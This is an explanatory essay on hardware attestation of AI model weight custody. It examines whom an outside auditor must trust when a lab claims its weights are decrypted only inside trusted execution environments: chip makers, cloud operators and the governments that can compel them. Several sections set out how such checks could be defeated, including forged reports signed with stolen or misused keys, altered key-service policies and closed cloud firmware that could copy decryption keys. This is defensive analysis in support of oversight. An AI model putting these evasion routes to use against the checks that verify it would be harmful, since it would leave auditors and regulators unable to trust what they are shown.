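# Whom an Attested Claim About AI Model Weights Asks Us to Trust: Chip Makers, Cloud Operators and Governments

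## What a weight-custody attestation says and who signs it

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, so the labs that build the most capable models try to keep the files secret. One way is to encrypt them and let only specially protected processors decrypt them. Such a processor can also produce an attestation report, which is a signed statement about itself, and a lab can give these reports to an auditor or regulator as evidence for its claims about its weights. The strength of this evidence depends on the company that made the processor, whoever houses the machine, and the governments that can give orders to either.

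Weights are worth stealing because they spare the thief nearly all the cost of developing the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since overtaken by newer models. A thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but might be able to work it out from the weights. A stolen copy runs without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, and the lab cannot get it back. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time leaked permanently.

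Governments worry about theft too. In a 2026 position statement on open-weight models, Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, quoted US Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. Weights are at least easier to guard than research insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a lab can isolate weights as discrete files on secured servers, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

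### The claim and the parties to it

A weight-custody claim is a lab's statement about where it holds its model weights and which machines and software can read them. The claim at issue here is that the weights stay encrypted in storage and that only approved software running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) ever decrypts them. A TEE is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer's software.

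*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, explains that techniques for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at this scale. The weights therefore have to be decrypted, and they stay readable in some machine's memory for as long as the model is running. The claim is about which machine that is and what else on it can see them.

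Engineers developed this kind of attestation largely for customers who did not want to trust a cloud company with their data. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company in this business, released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which lets a model's builder check a customer's machine before unlocking the weights there. "WCM protects the model from the customer", an OPAQUE executive told Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. An outside checker instead wants to check the lab that built the model. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argued that a third party can follow the same procedure as a user, requesting a report and reviewing the software it describes. The procedure does carry over, but the lab was one of the parties it was meant to protect. Now the lab is the party under suspicion,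 so some of the assurances it used to give itself are worth much less to an outside checker.

Suppose lab L runs its model on processors made by V, in cloud company C's data centre. L wrote the software that runs the model, and L also operates the key service, the program that holds the decryption key. C is the host, the party that operates the machine and has physical access to it. (A lab with its own data centre would be its own host.) A, the outside checker, is an auditor, regulator or other party that relies on the checked reports to judge L's claim.

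### How the machine produces its report

C first starts a confidential virtual machine for L. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical computer with others, under the control of a program called the hypervisor. C controls the hypervisor and can use it to read everything in the virtual machine's memory. A confidential virtual machine runs as a TEE, so the processor blocks those reads and disables the debugging tools that could observe the software as it runs.

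The main memory sits on separate chips, though, so the processor also has to encrypt whatever it keeps there. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor fetches data, decrypts it with a key specific to that virtual machine, works on it inside the protected area, and encrypts the result before writing it back. An administrator at C who copies the memory gets ciphertext.

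Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can also form a TEE and exchange data with the main processor over an encrypted link. The H100 produces separate attestation evidence, so A needs proof about both devices, and "V" may stand for two companies.

While C copies L's software into protected memory, the processor takes a measurement of it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into a TEE: a short string computed from the data, such that nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string. Memory comes in blocks called pages. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gave the rule that the processor maker AMD applies to each page, in slightly simplified form:

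LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

LD is the "launch digest", the running result so far, and ‖ means joining end to end. The metadata records details such as the page type. Each step includes the previous result, so a change to any page changes the final value. C can load tampered software, but it cannot then obtain the measurement of the proper version.

The launch measurement covers only what is in memory at launch, and ANSSI points out that software can add pages afterwards that no measurement reflects. The usual remedy is a chain in which the measured first program checks each later program before running it. The weights also arrive after launch, because L's measured software is a generic loader that fetches them once it is running. In the scheme of *Attestable Audit* (2026), A identifies the model by a hash of the weights, which the loader computes and binds into the report. A trusts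 the hash because A has already checked the loader's code. Gloria Z warns that two quite different models could end up with the same hash if the loader computes it too early or if the scheme leaves the order of the values vague.

The attestation report combines these facts in a statement of measurements and hardware state, signed with a private key held in the chip. As Powell describes it, AMD's version includes a chip identifier, the version numbers of the firmware (the maker's low-level software), the security settings, the launch measurement, and a 64-byte field that the software inside can fill with any data. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the report since.

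A has never encountered this particular chip, however, and a valid signature shows only that *some* key signed the report. V therefore issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given holder. V's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs one for the chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. (AMD's chain has this shape; other makers vary it.) Software checking the report follows the signatures up to V's root key, whose public half it already holds. This root key is the attestation root, and no higher authority vouches for it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the internet's main engineering body, that the checking software trusts a manufacturer because somebody has configured it to.

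### Checking the report and releasing the key

A report's signature stays valid even after the machine changes, so anyone could record a good report and send it again later. To prevent this, A first sends a nonce, a fresh unpredictable number, which the machine must return inside the signed report. A then knows that the report was signed after the nonce was sent. But Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine may have gathered the facts in the report long before signing it. A launch measurement dates from the launch, however recent the nonce.

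The verifier is the service or program that checks the report. It follows the certificate chain, confirms that V has not revoked any link, looks for the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value, which is what approved software or firmware should produce. In the example, V supplies the reference values for its firmware and L supplies those for its own programs. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the security claim, and the check is only as good as its coverage of the TCB. If a report establishes that the hardware is genuine but nothing about the code, A learns only that a TEE exists somewhere, as ANSSI puts it.

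Birkholz and colleagues describe two arrangements for verifying a machine's report. In the "passport" model, L's machine sends its report to a verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to A. In the "background-check" model, A receives the report itself and forwards it to a verifier, which A may well run on its own computer. The passport model is simpler for A, who needs to recognise only one signature, but it makes A depend on a verifier that L or C may have chosen.

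If the measurement matches, A knows which software is running but not whether it is safe. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE points out in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that if the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, the attested program has it too. Somebody therefore has to read the source code. Somebody also has to confirm that the running program was compiled from that source, because whoever compiles it could add code that isn't in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which other parties compile the same source and compare their output with the published program.

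NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict. It says commercial parties can agree on signed files, measured builds and logging rules without unrestricted review of each other's proprietary code, though high-assurance deployments may still need source review or an outside audit. Checking a lab that has reasons to mislead seems to be a high-assurance deployment. L can make its claim more credible by publishing every software release in a transparency log, a public, append-only record that makes a secretly substituted version detectable.

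The weights stay encrypted until key release, the step that hands over their decryption key only after a report has passed verification. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the software in the TEE places a temporary public key in its report and sends the report to the key service. The service verifies the report, encrypts the weights' key with that temporary public key, and sends it back. Only the software that holds the matching private key can decrypt it, so an impostor who relays another machine's valid report can't read the weights' key.

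In a small test by Siddique, the key service released a key to software with the approved measurement and refused one to a modified version. The test covered only the logic, using synthetic reports and a placeholder key. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The standard also requires the authorisation to be renewed. If it lapses, the machine must stop serving the model and wipe its key.

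The key service is the problem for A. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever can edit its rules can decrypt the weights, and in the example that is L. If L's key service also released the key to another, unprotected machine, the reports from the model's own machine would look the same. Running the key service inside the TEE solves this, because the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant for weights that capable states may try to steal, as effectively requiring this.

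Even a valid report describes only one protected machine, so it does not rule out another copy of the weights elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave backups outside the scope of their design, and they note that a model whose training finished outside a TEE was readable before anyone encrypted it.

### What A has to believe

L's claim holds only if every sentence in the left-hand column is true.

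| What A must believe | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The processor isolates the virtual machine and encrypts its memory as documented. | V |
| V's root and intermediate keys have certified only keys that sit in genuine chips. | V |
| Nobody has extracted the chip's signing key or tampered with the machine. | V for the chip's resistance, C for the building |
| The firmware in the report has no known hole that exposes the memory. | V, which repairs it, and C, which installs the repairs |
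| The measurements cover all the code that can reach the weights. | L, and C where it supplies part of the start-up code |
| The approved software does not leak the weights. | L, and whoever reviewed the source |
| The approved measurement comes from the reviewed source. | Whoever built the program, unless A can rebuild it |
| The weights inside belong to the model that L named. | L, through the loader's hash |
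| The verifier checked the right things against current reference values. | Whoever runs the verifier |
| The key service releases the key only to machines that pass. | L, or C if L uses C's key service |
| No readable copy exists outside the approved machines. | L |

V's signature appears on every report, but V vouches directly for only a few of these sentences. A can check some of the others itself by running the verifier, reading the source and repeating the build, but nothing in the procedure lets A check V's factory. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to a different problem, likewise makes the strength of the evidence depend on trust in the vendor's attestation infrastructure, as well as on the quality of the TEE and the freshness of the reference values. The last sentence in the table has even weaker support,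 because it rests on the word of L, the party that A set out to check.

### Lying, theft and compulsion

A party in the right-hand column can fail A by lying, by being robbed or hacked, or by obeying an order it could not refuse. For example, V might certify a key that sits in no chip because it has a private arrangement with L. An intruder might copy V's signing key and do the same without V's knowledge, or a government might order V to do it. In each case, someone outside any TEE can sign reports, and A receives one that passes every check but describes a machine that does not exist. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip. A cannot tell from the signature which of these happened, or whether any of them did.

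ANSSI puts the manufacturer, thieves in its supply chain and attackers with the power to coerce suppliers into a single category, and notes that confidential computing assumes that none of them will attack. This grouping is sensible for an engineer deciding what a chip can defend against, but for A, which of them caused a compromise matters because the remedies have little in common.

A can guard against lying by asking what the party would gain from a lie and lose if caught, and by looking for a second party that would not share the gain. L clearly has a motive to overstate how well it guards its weights. Whether V has any motive to help L do so is a separate question.

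A party that has suffered a theft usually wants to repair the damage. Once someone notices the theft, V can revoke certificates and repair firmware, and verifiers can refuse reports from machines that have not installed the repair. Thieves also have targets besides signing keys. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud company, changes one policy in the key service there, and decrypts the weights. If that happened to L, every report in A's files could still be accurate.

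A government can compel even an honest company with strong security, so A can infer little from those qualities about what V or C would do under a lawful order. If the order requires secrecy, it would also bar the company from warning A afterwards. Replacing one supplier with another may not help if the same government can give orders to both.

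## The view that the chip maker is an acceptable root of trust

A has to accept some manufacturer's root key or do without attestation reports. Chip makers want A to accept it, many of the engineers who work on TEEs think it should, and several AI labs have published security plans that depend on it. Supporters argue that even if chip makers aren't beyond suspicion, A can trust V more easily than it can trust the people and programs that a TEE shuts out, and that without attestation A would have little except L's word.

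### Who drops out and who remains

A TEE is meant to shut out the host's software and the people who control it. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, lists the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud company's administrative tools among the things shut out. NVIDIA says this removes the host's operating system and hypervisor "from the trust equation".

L's staff are harder to remove, because L owns the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate its weights from the start of training, so that even the owner has no direct access. If the key service also runs inside a TEE, an engineer at L who wants a copy has to break the hardware or get code that leaks the weights past the reviewers. In this best case, A can stop worrying about administrators at L and C, but still has to worry about the reviewed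 code and the presumably much smaller group at V who can use the signing keys.

Relying on a chip maker's products is not much of a reason to rely on what it says about its customers. Supporters can argue that A already trusts these manufacturers, since A's own computer probably contains an Intel or AMD processor, and so will the machine that runs A's verifier. But A trusts the maker of its laptop not to sabotage something it sold to A, whereas attestation requires V to tell A the truth about a machine that V sold to somebody else, who may buy far more chips than A ever will.

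NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the evidence for a protected GPU comes partly from an AMD or Intel processor. Accepting the chip maker as the root of trust therefore also means trusting two makers to be honest, and a failure by either could expose the weights.

The comparison with L's bare word is more persuasive. Ruiloba Portilla observes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025) that regulations and voluntary commitments rely heavily on AI companies' reports about themselves, so regulators and the public mostly have to believe them. Attestation makes it harder for L to lie about the software on an attested machine, because L would need a flaw in the hardware, a stolen key or V's help.

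Attestation has other alternatives besides L's word. Ruiloba Portilla also lists staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and devices that inspect a data centre's network traffic, and concludes that no single method gives complete assurance. A could use several of these alongside attestation.

### Anthropic's design

AI labs have supported this approach since at least 2024. In May of that year, elsiejang1 reports, OpenAI called for extending trusted computing "into AI accelerators themselves" (accelerators are GPUs and other chips that do a model's arithmetic). The same month, Google DeepMind published a safety framework whose highest security level included TPUs, Google's own accelerators, with confidential computing. In June 2025, Anthropic set out a more detailed plan in a design guide it wrote with Pattern Labs. The guide covers inference (running a finished model) but not the design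 of protected training.

The design has three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the other two. The data owner, who sends questions to the model, wants to hide the questions and answers. The service provider runs the machines and wants to assure the other two that it cannot read the weights, questions or answers. Each party treats the others as possible attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, network and storage.

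The encrypted weights can therefore sit in ordinary cloud storage. A program on the host starts the TEE and carries messages in and out through one predefined channel. Release of the decryption key depends on signed measurements of the TEE's start-up process, its operating system and the program that runs the model.

The weights still have to reach the accelerator. In one version of the design, only the accelerator's own TEE can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along ciphertext that it cannot read. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. If the accelerator has no TEE, engineers can attach it to the main processor's TEE. The data then travels between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight".

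All of these versions still require trust in the root key. The guide makes the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that nobody has leaked the key and that the hardware measures software correctly. It lists several ways this could go wrong, including flaws in the chips, malicious parts planted at a supplier, a stolen signing key and advances in code-breaking. It recommends installing fixes promptly and, following RAND, employing experts to look for unknown flaws in the systems that guard the most sensitive models. These measures would help against V's mistakes but do almost nothing about a false report that V signed on purpose.

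This design has no role for A, and the closest is the data owner's. The guide says all parties should be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE, and A could ask for the same right. A could also ask for the key service's logs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. In the example, L would keep those logs, so A would need some reason to believe them.

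### A working audit

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge have shown that an outside party can get useful evidence this way. (*Attestable Audit*, from 2026, is a separate paper.) They wanted to let an auditor test a model when neither side trusts the other. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over its test questions because the developer could use them to cheat.

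In their scheme, each side encrypts its material with a public key that the TEE has attested to. The TEE decrypts both, runs the test, and signs a report that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The report goes into a transparency log. When someone later uses the model through another TEE, each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model that received the score.

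The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE offered by Amazon's cloud company, AWS. This limited the team to CPUs, so they chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compressed it to four bits per weight. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On the general-knowledge benchmark it scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave, $2.61 on the same processors without it, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and using these processors instead of a GPU multiplied it by about 22. The paper's introduction gives the total as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure leaves out the enclave. By the paper's own prices, the protected run cost about 48 times as much.

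The prototype shows that an outsider can learn something about a model without seeing the weights, and can check which model and which test produced the result. But the trial used Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so there was no secret to protect and no developer with a reason to cheat. AWS also supplied the TEE and ran the data centre, which made it both V and C. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each reader can choose which report to believe, but a single broken TEE could then leak the weights or the test.

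They expected that a version using GPUs with TEEs could bring the overhead down to about five times. The hardware has since improved on that, as the measurements below show, but most of the products built on it protect labs from other companies. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for labs that want to run their models on customers' machines without revealing the weights. It launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets labs use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, in October 2026, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says that labs operate and verify this environment themselves, with the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. That may be very attractive to a lab, but it leaves the machine under the control of the party A suspects.

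### Which accelerators support it

NVIDIA has the broadest support. Its H100, which elsiejang1 describes as the first GPU with confidential computing, began shipping with the feature in July 2023. By December 2026 NVIDIA listed three supported generations: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper's protected mode for servers with eight GPUs is generally available. Blackwell servers also support up to eight GPUs and encrypt the traffic between them.

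Eight Blackwell GPUs are enough to run a very large model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, a type of Blackwell GPU, or 1,464 gigabytes across eight. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the largest models have up to a few trillion weights, so some would need stronger compression or more GPUs.

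According to NVIDIA, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends a single security domain to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA said in July 2026 that the system was ramping into full production, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* named eleven companies, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, as adopters of its security features. Attesting the system requires evidence about the whole rack, which is more complicated than evidence about one chip. In a talk listed by CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one trusted system.

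Training a frontier model takes many more machines than one rack holds, and there is little evidence about attestation at that scale. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, turning on protection blocks the fast route that GPUs in different servers normally use to exchange data, so the data has to go through the main processors. They did not measure how much this slows the work. For now, A has much better grounds for expecting attestation of a model in use than of one in training.

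Other makers' accelerators are a bigger gap. In early 2026 elsiejang1 found no public documentation of a TEE on AMD's Instinct GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs lacked one. AMD's GPUs can connect to a TEE on the main processor, which is the weaker arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. Any of these companies may have added a TEE to its accelerators since.

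This matters because labs use several kinds of chips. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Trainium and TPUs as well as NVIDIA GPUs, according to elsiejang1. A would learn nothing about the weights on the other chips from the reports of Anthropic's NVIDIA machines, even if those reports were perfect. Such a lab can keep its most sensitive model on attested hardware only, or make a narrower claim.

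### What the protection costs

Measurements on Blackwell vary a good deal. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with protection on and off, and NVIDIA ran a similar comparison on its B300, a later Blackwell model. Yin and Wang (2026) tested the B300 and a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, and got less favourable results.

| Workload | Hardware | Cost of protection | Measured by |
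|---|---|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-weight model, tuned software | Four B200s | 1.5% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | Eight B200s | About 3% less | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same, with short answers | Eight B200s | 14% less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a small model, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a 397-billion-weight model | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less | NVIDIA |
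| Running language models | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | 13–27% less | Yin and Wang |
| Training | Eight B200s | Steps 11–24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, and the delays come from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. Encryption also slows traffic between GPUs by roughly 10–18%, and tuning can reduce the traffic but cannot eliminate the slowdown.

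Yin and Wang likewise blame the connection between processor and GPU. Tinfoil (2026) expects the problem to go away once systems such as Linux support a newer standard for hardware encryption of traffic to devices. Until then, a lab that runs its models on Blackwell with well-tuned software can't really cite cost as a reason to refuse attestation. It has a better excuse for training, where 11% of a large computing budget is a lot of money. None of this shows how secure the protection is, since Asad and Grunseid assumed its security and measured only speed.

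### Would V risk its reputation?

If V is the root of trust, A will want a reason to think V won't abuse that position. The usual answer is that V has too much to lose. V sells the same assurance to every customer, and rival labs may rely on it to guard their own weights. If V could certify a nonexistent machine to help L deceive A, it could also certify one to trick another lab's key service into releasing a key. A customer who learned that V had done this for L would have good reason to fear for its own keys.

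The market for confidential computing, which a chip maker would put at risk by forging a report, is growing. VentureBeat cites research by the analyst firm IDC and an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting the technology. Most of these were running pilots, and only 18% had it in production. A GPU maker would also put its much larger ordinary sales at some risk, though customers who buy chips for speed might not care about a forged report.

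This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on V getting caught. Let *g* be what V gains from a false report, *D* what it would lose if the forgery became public, and *p* the chance of that happening. For a company that cares only about money, forgery pays when

g > p × D

Suppose, for illustration, that the false report is worth $1 billion to V and exposure would cost it $100 billion. V should refuse if the chance of exposure is above 1%. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100 million and the forgery is profitable. A large customer base increases *D* but does little to raise *p*, because V could sign one false report for one auditor while every other customer's machine kept working perfectly. A could therefore infer very little from those customers' good experience. V's honesty depends mainly on whether anyone would notice such a report.

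Exposure might also harm V less than the argument assumes. Since the signature would not show who had used the key, V could say the key had been stolen. Customers tend to forgive a security failure more readily than a fraud. They may not even reward good security much. Ruiloba Portilla notes that makers can have an incentive to weaken security because it trades off against performance.

However, *g* is probably small in ordinary cases. Unless V has a financial stake in L, it gains nothing obvious by helping L exaggerate how well L guards its weights. A can reasonably think most chip makers would refuse such a request, even if the chance of exposure were low.

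The risk to V's reputation is a weaker deterrent for people who don't bear V's losses. A bribed employee might accept a large risk to the company for a modest payment, and a government that orders a forgery does not lose V's customers. But fear of bad publicity does give V a reason to guard its keys against thieves and its own staff, which helps A somewhat.

A can improve its position somewhat by asking L to publish its reports in a transparency log instead of showing them privately. A forgery by V and L would then have to survive inspection by anyone, including rival chip makers and future researchers, for as long as the log exists.

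## The view that the cloud operator must be trusted as well

The case for trusting the chip maker alone assumes that a trusted execution environment shuts out the cloud operator. In an October 2025 position paper, ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, accepts that confidential computing makes a cloud operator's attacks harder, but concludes that it isn't secure enough to stop a hostile administrator who goes after a particular target. On this view, anyone relying on the claim has to trust the cloud operator as well as the chip maker, or find other evidence that the operator isn't cheating.

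Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, sounds more optimistic. It writes that the operator has no access to an application's data as long as the hardware fully meets its requirements, which in practice means trusting the hardware supplier. This describes a TEE that works as designed, while ANSSI also considers what cloud companies sell and who has physical access to the machine.

### ANSSI's four attackers

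ANSSI wants users to decide which attackers they are worried about before they rely on the technology. It distinguishes four.

| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | What confidential computing does |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant, meaning another customer on the same machine | Its own virtual machine, and anything that leaks between neighbours | Adds a layer of defence, though ordinary virtual machines should already keep tenants apart |
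| A malicious administrator | The hypervisor, and every virtual machine before it starts | Offers the only hardware-based protection on the market, under two conditions |
| A physical attacker, such as a malicious cloud company | The memory chips and the wiring between components | Promises nothing, because chip makers exclude physical attacks |
| The manufacturer, its supply chain, or someone able to coerce suppliers | The private keys stored in the hardware | Promises nothing, because the design assumes the manufacturer's part is sound |

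The cloud operator can be both an administrator and a physical attacker. An employee who logs in from another city has only an administrator's powers, but the company can also send someone to the machine with tools.

Even against a remote administrator, the protection depends on attestation covering the whole TCB and on L hardening its software against the host. Operating systems normally trust the hardware they run on. In a virtual machine, C simulates much of that hardware and can make it misbehave, for example by sending interrupts that the software doesn't expect. ANSSI cites several successful attacks of this kind.

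A can't rely on an official certificate either. According to ANSSI, none of the main TEEs for remote computing, from AMD, Arm and Intel, had gone through Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, and the scheme had no evaluation profile for them.

ANSSI therefore advises users who think their provider may be hostile not to rely on confidential computing, and to move instead to a provider they trust or to dedicated hardware in a building they control. This is sensible advice for L, but it could leave A worse off. If L moves its model to its own data centre, C can no longer steal the weights, but L then holds the machine and is the only party on site.

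### Code that the cloud supplies

C may also have its own software inside the supposedly protected boundary. ANSSI points out that the cloud company often adds parts to the confidential virtual machine that the customer can neither replace nor inspect, so L may not have written everything in it.

Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the confidential virtual machines of the three largest cloud companies. Even assuming flawless chips and ignoring side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues), they found that every product required trust in the cloud company. The table shows the situation in early 2025.

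| Product | First-stage firmware | Record of later start-up stages |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, AMD chips | Closed source | Virtual TPM inside the virtual machine, also closed source |
| AWS, AMD chips | Open source | Virtual TPM outside the virtual machine |
| Google Cloud, AMD chips | Closed source | Virtual TPM, which the researchers assumed was outside |
| Google Cloud, Intel chips | Closed source | Registers in the TEE, which Google's firmware fills in |

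The first-stage firmware runs before anything else in the virtual machine and starts the operating system. A dishonest C could add code to it that copies the weights' key once the key service has released it. The processor would measure this code correctly, but the measurement would match the reference value because C supplies that value. A could not tell that the code was dishonest, because only C has the source.

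*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security company CENSUS, describes this problem in tests of Google's machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100s. CENSUS matched the firmware's measurement to a file that Google had signed. Google did not provide the source, so CENSUS could confirm that the machine ran Google's firmware but could not check what the firmware did. KRAB Framework's *Platform Baselines*, an anonymous reference list, also describes this firmware as closed source.

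AWS publishes its firmware, so A could compile it and check the measurement. But Eisoldt and colleagues found that the AMD report on AWS covered only the firmware, not the operating system it started. AWS also ran each customer's disk image through a closed tool before launch, and customers couldn't get the altered image back, so even L could not have told A exactly which operating system was running.

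The usual way to cover the later stages is with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a record of what a computer loads as it starts. Each entry updates a register, much as each page updates the launch digest.

Cloud companies can't fit a separate TPM chip for every virtual machine, so they use a virtual TPM, or vTPM, a program that imitates the chip. If C controls that program, C could make it record that the approved operating system started when a different one did. ANSSI says that users couldn't trust a vTPM that runs outside the virtual machine, alongside the hypervisor, even if they had its source code.

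Azure's vTPM ran inside the protected machine, in a paravisor, a small layer of software between the customer's operating system and the hypervisor. This is a better place, but the paravisor was closed source, so Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that customers had to trust Microsoft. The paravisor also fetched AMD's report only once, at start-up, and handed out the saved copy afterwards, so A could not have put a fresh nonce in the chip's own report. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that the vTPM's measurements and the virtual machine's cover different components, so a checker can't match them to tie the machine to the hardware. Microsoft has since developed an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL, which KRAB Framework lists as handling the reports of Azure's Intel machines.

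These gaps affect the GPU too. CENSUS found that the H100's report covers the GPU's firmware but not the driver, the program on the main processor that loads the firmware and sets up the encrypted link. A compromised driver could undermine that link while the GPU's report stayed correct. A has to check the driver through the main processor's start-up record, which may be the record that C controls.

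L may also install C's management agent, a program that lets C configure and monitor the virtual machine from inside. If the agent is privileged, a dishonest C could use it to read files or run commands. Even if the report covered the agent, it would show only that C's approved program was present. L can omit the agent, but ANSSI warns that L might then lose remote administration and automatic set-up.

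### Keys and full measurement

If L uses C's key management service, C can decrypt the stored weights elsewhere without attacking the TEE or changing any report. Some clouds let customers supply their own key ("bring your own key"), but ANSSI says this doesn't solve the problem, because the customer still has to hand the key to the cloud company and trust the company with it.

The alternative is a key service outside C's control that releases the key only after checking the whole TCB. An outage at either C or the key service can then stop the model from starting. CENSUS compared an external service with a key that the virtual machine creates and seals with its vTPM. Whoever runs the external service can refuse to release the key again if something goes wrong, but no outsider can revoke a sealed key.

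A customer-run key service protects L from C, but the customer here is L, so A would be trading the risk that C misuses the key for the risk that L does. A would do better with a service run by someone independent of both L and C, or one inside a TEE whose code A has reviewed. L might well object to an independent service, since its operator could prevent L's model from starting.

Full measurement would deal with most of the hidden code. ANSSI asks cloud companies to publish the firmware and any vTPM, to have the chip measure the firmware, and to have each stage measure the next until the record includes the application's files. It also asks that customers be able to replace these parts, or at least rebuild them from source. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) similarly states that a verifier must be able to reconstruct the chain of measurements and check every link to avoid trusting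 the cloud blindly.

In October 2025, ANSSI considered this impossible on the confidential virtual machines that cloud operators were selling. Customers who rented a whole physical server could already do it with expert help.

A would still need the right reference values. In posts from April 2026 on his blog Unmitigated Risk, the security engineer Ryan Hurst shows how quickly these multiply. A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders (the programs that start the operating system), four kernels and three initial disk images has 72 valid combinations on one hardware model, and 360 across five hardware models. Verifiers usually avoid this by checking a log of individual start-up events instead of the final values. L could make A's job much easier by using one fixed software image on every machine that holds the weights.

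If every stage were measured and open to review, A would no longer have to trust C's software. But C would still have the machine in its building, however much source code was published.

### Who checks the report

C often offers to verify the reports as well. Azure, for example, has its own attestation service, which customers can use or replace. If A accepts the result from C's verifier, a dishonest C could sign a passing result for a machine that should have failed. Hurst points out that customers are still trusting their cloud provider if it both runs the TEE and verifies it. Azure's service itself runs in a TEE, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that its code was closed and that users could check its measurement only against a value from Microsoft.

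An outside verifier avoids this circularity. The best-known example is Intel Trust Authority, which Intel describes as a neutral third party independent of cloud companies. It accepts evidence from Intel's TEEs and NVIDIA's GPUs, among others, and returns a signed token with its findings. Intel opened it to the public in September 2023 and made it free in June 2025 for customers using TEEs on Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud. NEAR AI, which sells access to AI models, uses it so that the company running the machine is not the one verifying it. NEAR AI says it keeps the raw evidence available for anyone who wants to check both companies.

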